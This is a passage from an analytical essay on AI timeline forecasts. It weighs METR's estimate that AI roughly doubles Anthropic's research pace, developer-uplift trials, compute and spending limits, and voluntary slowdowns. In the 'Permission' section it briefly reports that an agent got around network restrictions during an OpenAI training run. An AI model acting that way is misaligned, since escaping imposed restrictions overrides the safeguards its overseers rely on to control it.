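| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
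| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon at OpenAI doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, but the 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. The same pattern appears between o3 and Opus 4.5. It also fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

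The 80% row is fragile, however, because it extrapolates from two bands of tasks that are both far longer than 15 minutes. If success on the longer tasks had been 30% in October instead of 35%, the formula would give an 80% horizon of 36 minutes, even though doing worse on long tasks is no reason to think AI is more reliable on short ones. OpenAI's researchers may also have begun to delegate harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

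For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch's work is mostly research and writing, so this result is more relevant to TED-AI than to AC. But the standard is demanding, and a model can improve a great deal before meeting it.

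### Developers and companies

METR also tested whether AI makes programmers faster. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models of the time had a horizon of around an hour on METR's tests, so success on those tests didn't guarantee that AI would speed up experts working in familiar code.

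METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, found speed-ups of 1.2x for developers from the first trial and 1.04x for new recruits, though METR considered these figures too low. The results moved from a slowdown to a modest speed-up while the horizon on tests grew about fivefold. If the trials are accurate, AI's benefit to real work grew much less than its test results. A better trial would be hard to run now, because a fair comparison needs developers who are willing to work without AI.

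Company records show larger effects on activity. In July 2026, He and colleagues described a firm that had doubled its number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a body of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. A pull request is an intermediate product, because someone still has to review it, combine it with other work and decide whether anybody wants the result.

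This difference doesn't require the AI's code to be bad. Suppose coding became 2.8 times faster and nothing else changed. If coding had been 36% of the work behind a release, the whole would go

$$\frac{1}{0.64 + 0.36/2.8} \approx 1.3$$

times faster, which matches the 30%. The finding is therefore compatible with AI that is very good at coding and little help with the rest. It counts against reading uplift in coding as uplift in finished products, and it says little about how soon AC might arrive.

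Adoption is an even less direct measure of ability. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a record time horizon won't by itself persuade companies to hand over work. Either low reliability or ordinary caution about capable tools would explain these figures, so they hardly help to choose between the clusters.

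### What would separate the clusters

The interpretation that best suits the short cluster is that tests run ahead of real work by a roughly constant factor. Naam's 33-fold gap is then about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months at four months per doubling, and some of it is only a difference in how people measured the tasks. OpenAI's 50% figures support this. But even a 10-month delay is a problem for a forecast of SAR in 2027 that relies on tests, and fits 2028 or 2029 better.

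Someone in the middle cluster can say that test results carry over quickly where a company can build a check and slowly where success depends on judgement. This agrees with the results on METR's newer tasks and with the modest rise in software releases. It probably fits the present evidence best, but it is also the least risky claim, because almost any uneven result would agree with it.

The best evidence for long timelines is that reliability on real work has hardly improved while test scores have risen sharply. But the rise from 23% to 46% at OpenAI is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that tests measure little beyond familiarity with tests.

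A company could settle much of this by drawing a random sample of its staff's assignments every quarter, before anyone had tried AI on them. Staff who know the work would estimate how long each takes, and the people who needed the results would accept or reject them without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. The sample would have to include plenty of tasks under an hour, so that the 80% horizon could be measured rather than extrapolated. If that horizon grew as fast as the 50% horizon at OpenAI, it would go from about 16 minutes in October 2026 to nearly an hour and a half by October 2027. At its own apparent rate, it would reach only about 25 minutes. The faster growth would favour the short and middle clusters, and results on assignments that need judgement would then help to separate those two. In the middle cluster's forecasts, these results lag years behind the results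 on code, while a short forecast for TED-AI depends on them rising almost as fast.

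## How much is AI speeding up AI research?

AI research is the real-world work that matters most for short timelines, because speeding it up can bring the next model sooner. It is also hard for outsiders to observe. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt so far to measure the speedup, but Anthropic kept most of the key evidence out of the public version.

### What METR examined and found

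METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Their list of what they could see, which Mowshowitz reproduces on his blog, thezvi, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, counts of code changes, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys of how much AI speeds up each team's work. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and tokens (model usage), according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

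The unreleased models make a big difference to the result. The Indian Express lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. The two interpretations lead to quite different forecasts, because a jump brings all later milestones forward by the same number of months, while a faster rate brings more distant milestones forward by more.

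METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. It compares growth since October 2025 with growth before then:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main AECI analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, but 1.3x or 3x wouldn't be surprising |

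The second and third rows come from Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The 1.4x figure is the hardest to reconcile with generalising from Anthropic. One possible explanation is that Anthropic improved unusually slowly before October 2025 and has since been catching up with its competitors. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate and AECI's focus on easily verified tasks as reasons its estimate might be too high. It also lists reasons the estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months. Most METR staff on the project agreed on roughly 2x for well-specified tasks, but the team still had disagreements.

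Anthropic's earlier published estimates were lower than METR's. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5x or more, and the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7x. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9x, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues used that figure for their November forecasts.

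This 80% is harder to check than the 1.9x because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. At least two other things could explain part of the acceleration. One is the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that these models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so nearly a year of the baseline may reflect an older, slower trend. But companies were already using reasoning models well before October 2025, so this explains a low baseline better than it explains why progress sped up afterwards.

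The other explanation, from Tadepalli, is that Anthropic had more computing power for experiments. METR's confident statement was about training compute, but a company could double the number of small experiments it runs while its largest training runs grow at the usual rate.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

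Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster and increase the risks that worry METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

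Anthropic's earlier statements count against the suspicion that it wanted to look fast because it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below 2x. A private version hedged more, with a central estimate slightly under 2x. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but allowed that the real number might exceed 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and concluded that, overall, the public report understated the acceleration.

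### From overall pace to researcher uplift

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's 2x figure to the productivity gain that Anthropic's researchers would need. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report.

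Her first step separates software from training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add up. Let $s$ be the share of normal progress that comes from software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate and software improves $x$ times as fast as before, the total pace doubles when

$$(1-s) + s\,x = 2, \quad \text{so} \quad x = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

For overall AI progress to double in speed, software has to improve three times as fast if it normally supplies half of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two-thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

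The next step separates labour from experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and AI assistance doesn't give them more chips. Cotra uses a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics, in which labour $L$ and experiment compute $E$ are equally important:

$$\text{pace of software progress} \propto \sqrt{L \times E}$$

With $E$ unchanged, making software progress $x$ times faster requires $x^2$ times as much labour. Cotra's figure of 2 to 3 times faster therefore corresponds to 4 to 9 times as much labour.

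The same method can be applied to METR's other figures. This table assumes that AI causes 80% of the acceleration and that software supplies half of normal progress:

| Total speed-up | Part due to AI | Software speed-up needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.24x | 1.5x | 2.2x |
| 1.4x | 1.32x | 1.6x | 2.7x |
| 1.9x | 1.72x | 2.4x | 6x |
| 3x | 2.6x | 4.2x | 18x |

METR's fairly narrow range of 1.3x to 3x for the pace of progress corresponds to a wide range of researcher productivity, from about twice to 18 times the normal level. The uplift required also depends heavily on how important experiments are relative to labour. In the 1.9x row, it would be about 15x if labour had a third of the weight instead of half, and about 4x if labour had two-thirds.

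Cotra then raises her estimate to allow for ideas getting harder to find. A company that discovers improvements faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more research. For example, suppose a company's human research staff and experiment compute each used to double every year, which was just enough to keep software improving steadily. To keep software improving twice as fast, total research input has to double every six months. Staff and experiment compute still double only once a year, so AI uplift also has to double every six months to make up the difference. An initial uplift of 4x would have to reach 8x after half a year. If software has to improve three times as fast, the initial 9x would have to reach 36x.

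Cotra estimates the present uplift at about 10x but says it could be substantially more or less. That is near the low end in the invented example. She compares a 10x uplift to a time warp where a researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside. This is worth far more than having ten researchers, who would have to divide the work and coordinate.

If AI only doubles what Anthropic's researchers can do, software progress should be about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anyone confident of that doubling should suspect that METR's estimate is too high, or that something other than AI caused more of the acceleration. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used almost the same definition of uplift as Cotra and called 4x very unlikely. Cotra's estimate for six months later is more than twice that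 figure.

### Do employees' own reports agree?

Cotra points out that her 10x is surprisingly close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported for October. The 12x is about double what they reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal polls on the company's Slack, which people answered with little effort. They also describe individuals' gains, which don't fully carry over to the company.

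It isn't even clear what the 12x measures. Infobae describes it as working 12 times faster, and The Indian Express as being 12 times as productive. In a separate survey of AI users that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median speed-up of 3x but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4x to 2x. AI makes some tasks so quick that people do many they would otherwise have skipped, and these are usually worth less. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, a 12x speed-up would mean roughly 6x to 8x as much value. This is within Cotra's range for the initial uplift, although nobody knows whether the ratio is the same for such large speed-ups.

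METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of surveys in its review of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). It objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed developers down but they believed it had made them faster, so self-reports can be wrong even about the direction of the effect.

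Records of code avoid this problem, but the amount of code is not a direct measure of research output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that this implies an uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone, provided a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with him. In a simple model where coding has a third of the weight in research, eight times as much code multiplies research output by $8^{1/3}$, which is 2. If coding has a fifth of the weight, the result is only 1.5. Both figures would be lower if AI writes longer code to do the same job.

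Together, the records and surveys make it hard to believe that AI has no effect on Anthropic's research. But they don't show whether the uplift is 3x or 10x, and in the table above, 3x would fit an overall speed-up of about 1.4x.

### Anthropic's threshold and its automation index

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version sets it at twice the fastest sustained rate of overall progress before AI contributed much to research. Progress must have reached that rate, or Anthropic must expect it to, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI rather than to computing power or other inputs.

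Anthropic wrote in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

Whether Anthropic has reached the 2x threshold depends partly on what counts as the normal rate. METR's 1.9x compares recent progress with the average over a period of about a year and a half. The policy compares it with the fastest sustained rate, which may have been higher than that average. Anthropic could therefore accept all of METR's figures and still argue that it hasn't quite reached 2x, but the interval of 1.5x to 2.8x is too wide for anyone to be confident of that.

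Anthropic also reported, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. Extrapolating from the same data, Todd projects that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

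This index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else stayed the same, research labour would go only

$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times faster. A 6x uplift would therefore have to come mostly from AI assisting with work that people still lead. That fits what Anthropic told METR, which was that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant and contributes little fully autonomous work so far. It also means that the speed-up could grow considerably if AI begins to lead the rest.

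### Can the loop sustain itself?

AI can double the pace of research without starting a runaway process, in which research keeps speeding up even if an AI company gets no more chips or staff. Whether a runaway process starts depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose AI does all the research, and that every time the total research effort so far doubles, software efficiency doubles $r$ times. When software becomes twice as efficient, the company can do twice as much AI research on the same chips. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes

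$$2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

times as long as the one before. If $r$ is 1.5, each doubling takes 21% less time than the last, so progress speeds up. If $r$ is exactly 1, the pace stays constant. If $r$ is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer and progress gradually slows. The condition for a self-sustaining loop is therefore that $r$ is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of software efficiency.

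The need to run experiments can make the condition stricter. If the number of experiments is fixed, and labour and experiments are equally important, doubling AI labour increases research input by a factor of only about 1.4. The loop then needs $r$ to be greater than 2. But better software lets a company train a small test model to the same level with less computing power. If each doubling of efficiency lets the company run twice as many useful experiments, the condition returns to $r$ greater than 1. The real threshold is probably in between, because some ideas can only be shown to work in very large training runs.

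Estimates of $r$ leave the question open. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a central value of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Even the lower end of the requirement falls well inside that range. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from AI companies to try to estimate how easily labour can replace experiment compute. One version of their analysis suggested that it can do so easily, while another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggested that it hardly can. In July 2026, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote a note for METR on whether feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

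METR's assessment of Anthropic found no sign that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But METR wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Even if no bottleneck appears for a year, that wouldn't show that $r$ is above 1, because Anthropic is still adding chips and staff. These additions can keep research accelerating for a while even if the loop couldn't sustain itself without them.

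Cotra writes in the subtitle that, on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence could follow within a year if "acceleration compounds". Acceleration will compound only if each improvement in AI increases uplift by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. METR's measurement covers one year, which is too short to tell whether a pace that has doubled will stay there or is about to double again.

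### Evidence for a smaller effect

The most important contrary evidence comes from OpenAI, where recent growth on an internal capabilities index is only about 1.2 times Epoch's estimate for the industry since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the two figures use different versions of the index and overlapping periods, but the ratio is well below 1.9.

The headcount trade in OpenAI's staff survey also supports this, as it implied an uplift of about 1.7x. If software supplies half of progress, that uplift gives an overall speed-up of about 1.15x in Cotra's model, very close to the index's figure. At Anthropic, reported uplift and measured progress are also consistent, but both are much higher.

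The gap between the two companies may exist because Anthropic's unreleased models are much better at research, or because the company uses them better. It may instead exist because the companies asked their staff different questions and measured progress with different tests, in which case the apparent agreement at each company is partly luck. A trade in headcount is probably a more careful way to measure uplift than a Slack poll, so OpenAI's lower figure is somewhat more credible as a measure of what current agents are worth, though it doesn't cover models that only Anthropic has.

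In September, Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that results on OpenAI's real research tasks were flat. OpenAI's October figures weaken that claim, since success on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March. But they don't resolve his concern about reliability, because OpenAI's implied 80% horizon barely grew. An assistant that often succeeds at hard tasks but fails at many easy ones can be very useful to researchers who check its work and still be a poor replacement for them.

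Kirgis and colleagues found a similar limit in a July 2026 study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and both models are older than those METR studied. The result is also compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, where researchers direct the agents instead of leaving them to produce a whole paper. It is better evidence against the idea that AI is close to choosing and judging research on its own, as SAR requires.

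### What follows for each cluster

If METR's central estimate is right, it supports the short cluster's claim that critics doubted most, that AI would speed up research considerably before it could do the research alone. Forecasting SAR in 2027 still requires assuming that the speed-up will keep growing. At a constant 1.9x, a milestone that was ten years away at Anthropic's old pace would still be a little over five years away.

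People with middle timelines who expected only a small speed-up before AI could do all the coding would be wrong about that, and should move to earlier dates. Those who expect a long gap between SAR and TED-AI can keep most of it, since METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and was less sure about broader ones.

If the true figure is 1.3x, AI makes researchers only about twice as productive, and forecasters who moved their dates earlier because of METR should return to roughly their August forecasts. Kokotajlo's August forecast was already short, so the lower figure wouldn't refute his view, but it would remove the main reason for the November revisions. It would fit the middle cluster's forecasts best, because those forecasters assumed AI would help with research about this much.

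How much faster AI research should shorten a long forecast depends more on the reason for the forecast than on which estimate of the speed-up is right. Erdil expected AI research to be nearly as hard to automate as other remote work, so a 6x labour uplift at Anthropic would be a serious problem for his view, but a 2x uplift would not. For someone who thinks AI needs a new architecture, the effect depends on whether faster research would also bring that discovery sooner. If the remaining obstacle is collecting data from hospitals, law firms and building sites, even a threefold speed-up on well-specified tasks inside Anthropic would bring the date forward only slightly.

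## Will computing power, money and permission keep growing?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, but most forecasts of dates before the mid-2030s still depend on computing power growing for some years. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, argues that compute, spending and research staff can't grow at recent rates much beyond 2030, so either AI becomes good enough by about then to sustain its own progress, or progress slows. The article defines AGI as AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans.

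### Chips, power and staff

80,000 Hours gives these growth rates:

| Input | Recent growth |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading models | More than 4x a year |
| All compute for training and running AI | About 3x a year |
| Spending on AI chips | About 2x a year |
| Efficiency of those chips at AI work | About 1.6x a year |
| Compute saved by better algorithms | About 3x a year |
| OpenAI's staff | 10x from 2021 to March 2025 |

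Training compute grew faster than total compute because companies gave training a larger share of their chips, which they can't do indefinitely.

Chips are probably the tightest limit. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all the leading AI chips. Until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for phones, but AI chips now take up around half, so switching over the rest allows only one more doubling. After that TSMC has to build new factories, which need lithography machines that only ASML makes. 80,000 Hours thinks that ASML, even at full capacity, might support only 20% more chips each year from 2029. If each year's chips are also 30% more efficient, compute would grow about 1.56x a year, roughly half the current multiple.

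Electricity is a looser limit. At current sales, AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold increase by 2030 would take that to 40%. The research organisation RAND estimates that AI will need 117 gigawatts in 2028, about 8% of US supply. Power plants take years to build, but electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price to get it sooner.

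If OpenAI's staff kept growing tenfold every four years, the company would have 30,000 employees in 2029 and 300,000 in 2033. The group 80,000 Hours expects the research workforce to grow more slowly in the early 2030s unless AI can do the researchers' work by then.

Epoch AI's *AI 2030* concludes that exponential growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will likely continue to 2030. Growth can stay exponential at a lower rate, so this conflicts less with forecasts of a slowdown than it seems to.

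### Can the money keep up?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. The table extends that growth rate and compares the spending with the revenue of the leading AI developers. That revenue is about $100 billion a year and has been a little more than tripling each year. 80,000 Hours puts $10 trillion at just under 10% of world output.

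| Year | Four companies' spending at 77% growth | Share of today's world output | Frontier AI revenue at 3x growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.7% | $0.1 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 1.2% | $0.3 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 2% | $0.9 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 4% | $2.7 trillion |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 7% | $8.1 trillion |

All investment, including houses and roads, is roughly a quarter of world output. If the trend continued, four companies would account for more than a quarter of that investment by 2030 and almost half by 2031. The trend therefore has to end by the early 2030s, unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster.

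The trend could easily end sooner. On these figures, the companies would spend over $8 trillion from 2026 to 2029, before AI revenue first overtook their yearly spending in 2030. (The comparison is rough, since some of the spending isn't on AI and the four companies have other income.) If revenue only doubled each year, it would reach $1.6 trillion in 2030, and investors probably wouldn't pay for $7 trillion of data centres. If revenue kept growing 5.5x a year, as it did in the first nine months of 2026, it would pass $10 trillion in under three years, and lack of money would not limit growth.

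Neither rate is a safe guide. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives an annualised growth rate of 8,400% for Anthropic's revenue. At that rate, a company earning $50 billion would pass the world's economic output in under two years, so the trend had to end soon, but a forecaster can't tell from this whether it will end at $100 billion or $5 trillion. Confidence can also fall quickly. According to Zvi, the market fell so much in November that President Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive.

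More money can also increase the supply of chips. TSMC has invested about $150 billion over the last five years, roughly a fifth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. If AI brought in trillions of dollars, TSMC and ASML would have a strong reason to expand faster than they now plan, though new factories would still take years to build.

### Can better software replace chips?

At recent rates, effective compute grows 12x a year. The next table shows what happens if compute growth falls to 1.56x:

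| Case | Software gain a year | Growth in effective compute | Time for what now takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute still grows 4x | 3x | 12x | 2 years |
| Compute slows, software doesn't | 3x | 4.7x | 3.2 years |
| Compute slows, software improves half as fast | 1.7x | 2.7x | 5 years |
| Compute slows, software improves twice as fast | 9x | 14x | 1.9 years |

AI that doubled the speed of software progress would fully make up for the slower chips. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's software is already improving two to three times as fast as it used to, which would be enough.

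But Anthropic got that speed-up while its supply of chips for experiments was growing. 80,000 Hours expects slower compute growth to slow algorithmic progress, because researchers would have fewer experiments to learn from. If so, the case in which software improves half as fast is the realistic one, unless AI labour can largely replace experiments. Estimates of whether it can conflict, as the previous section explained, so people who disagree about the feedback loop will also disagree about how much a chip shortage matters.

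### How the yearly chance falls

Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs. The chance of reaching it in a given year therefore depends on how far developers get in that year. Let $h$ be the chance that AGI arrives during any tenfold increase in effective compute, provided it hasn't arrived before, and let $G$ be the yearly growth factor. The chance of arrival in one year is then

$$1-(1-h)^{\log_{10} G}$$

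With an invented $h$ of 10%, counting from the start of 2027:

| | Growth stays at 12x | Growth falls to 2.7x after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance after 2030 | 11% | 4% |
| 50% chance by | 2033 | 2036 |
| 80% chance by | 2041 | 2056 |

The slowdown moves the median by only three years but the 80% date by fifteen. So "by 2030 or slower" is mainly an argument for a long tail, and someone who fully accepts it can still have a median in the mid-2030s.

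80,000 Hours gives about a 40% chance to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a medium scenario before 2036, and 30% to everything else. It warns that these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. If "the next few years" ends with 2029, the yearly chance falls from roughly 15% in that period to 11% in the medium one. The article's phrase "decreases substantially" suggests a steeper decline.

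The argument also assumes that AGI depends on the inputs that are about to slow, as it does if present methods can reach AGI with more compute and better algorithms. If AGI instead requires a new architecture that can be tested on small models, there is less reason to treat 2030 as special.

### Ord's earlier limit

Toby Ord expects scaling to weaken sooner because of the cost of running the models. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he points out that METR's chart shows the length of the tasks AI can do but not what it costs to have AI do them. He suspects that this cost has been rising even faster than their length.

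His explanation starts from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics contest, 100 times more inference (computing power spent on running the model) raised the score from around 20% to around 80%. Using 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, about half as many points. At that rate, matching the full gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A company can spread the one-time cost of training over all its users, but it pays for inference on every task. If most of the recent gains come from letting models think for longer, hard tasks will stay expensive.

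Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer reasoning useful. It disputes how long the cost lasts, because the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, so the same score cost about a third as much, even at a higher price per token. Epoch AI also considers the 10,000-fold figure shaky, since it comes from a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis, and better training algorithms can double the slope.

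At Epoch's rates, AI that costs ten times as much as the people it would replace becomes competitive after 12 to 17 months. This delay matters for forecasts of HLMI, which requires AI to be cheaper than human workers, but it doesn't add decades. The rates may overstate what small models can do, because these models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work. Even if existing abilities keep getting cheaper, new ones may be too expensive for anyone to use when they first appear.

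In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", because companies could still increase reinforcement learning tenfold before it matched the compute used for pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again. Companies have probably made much of this increase already, since 80,000 Hours reports that reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute. The reported growth in time horizons up to November is very weak evidence against Ord's prediction, because 2027 hasn't begun and he had warned that a benchmark that ignores cost might not show the slowdown. A better test in 2027 would be how much AI can do for a fixed budget.

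Training data could also run short. Reinforcement learning has eased the shortage in mathematics and coding, where a company can have a model attempt 100,000 problems, keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them. It helps much less with the shortage Tadepalli describes in other fields. The AI Futures model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, which is more plausible for AC than for TED-AI.

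### Permission

Governments and companies could also slow AI on purpose, even if chips and money are plentiful. The AI Futures forecasts assume they won't, and 80,000 Hours gives its estimates of 40%, 30% and 30% "absent a major pause".

There were several short pauses in training in 2026. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. In late September, after an agent got around network restrictions during a training run, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. But within two months it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

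Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes laws that would limit how quickly companies can develop AI. These laws would let regulators block training runs they considered too dangerous and would require companies to meet safety thresholds before going further.

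Anthropic has started to slow down voluntarily. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is transferring more than 100 additional employees to safety work. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, although smaller research projects are continuing. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build more powerful ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

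The waiting period matters most for a feedback loop. If SAR is four model generations away, a 90-day wait per generation adds about a year in total, and a 14-day wait adds about two months. The real delay would be shorter, since older models could keep helping in the meantime.

A company that slows down alone can delay the first SAR only by as much as its lead over the next company. The leading US companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models generally trail by 6 to 12 months, according to Mathur. A long delay therefore requires rules that bind everyone, and in early December these were still proposals. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, while *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence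 altogether. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Zvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they aren't providing all of it.

### What is feasible and what will happen

A forecast of what is technically feasible leaves these decisions out. Adding a fixed delay isn't enough to turn it into a forecast of what will happen, because people are most likely to slow AI down when it is advancing quickly or behaving dangerously.

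Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that SAR is feasible in 2027. She expects a deliberate slowdown with 40% probability if it is and 10% if it isn't, and assumes that any slowdown would push SAR past 2027. The chance that SAR actually arrives in 2027 is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Now suppose 2027 ends and nobody has slowed anything down. The chance that SAR arrived is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.6}{0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = 50\%$$

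Her 50% is lower than her 60% because the absence of a slowdown is itself a sign that AI wasn't advancing so fast. The AI Futures condition in August, "as fast as is technically feasible", corresponds to her 60%. The November condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", could mean 60% if one imagines a world in which nobody may slow down, or 50% if one waits to see whether anyone does.

### Which forecasts each limit would delay

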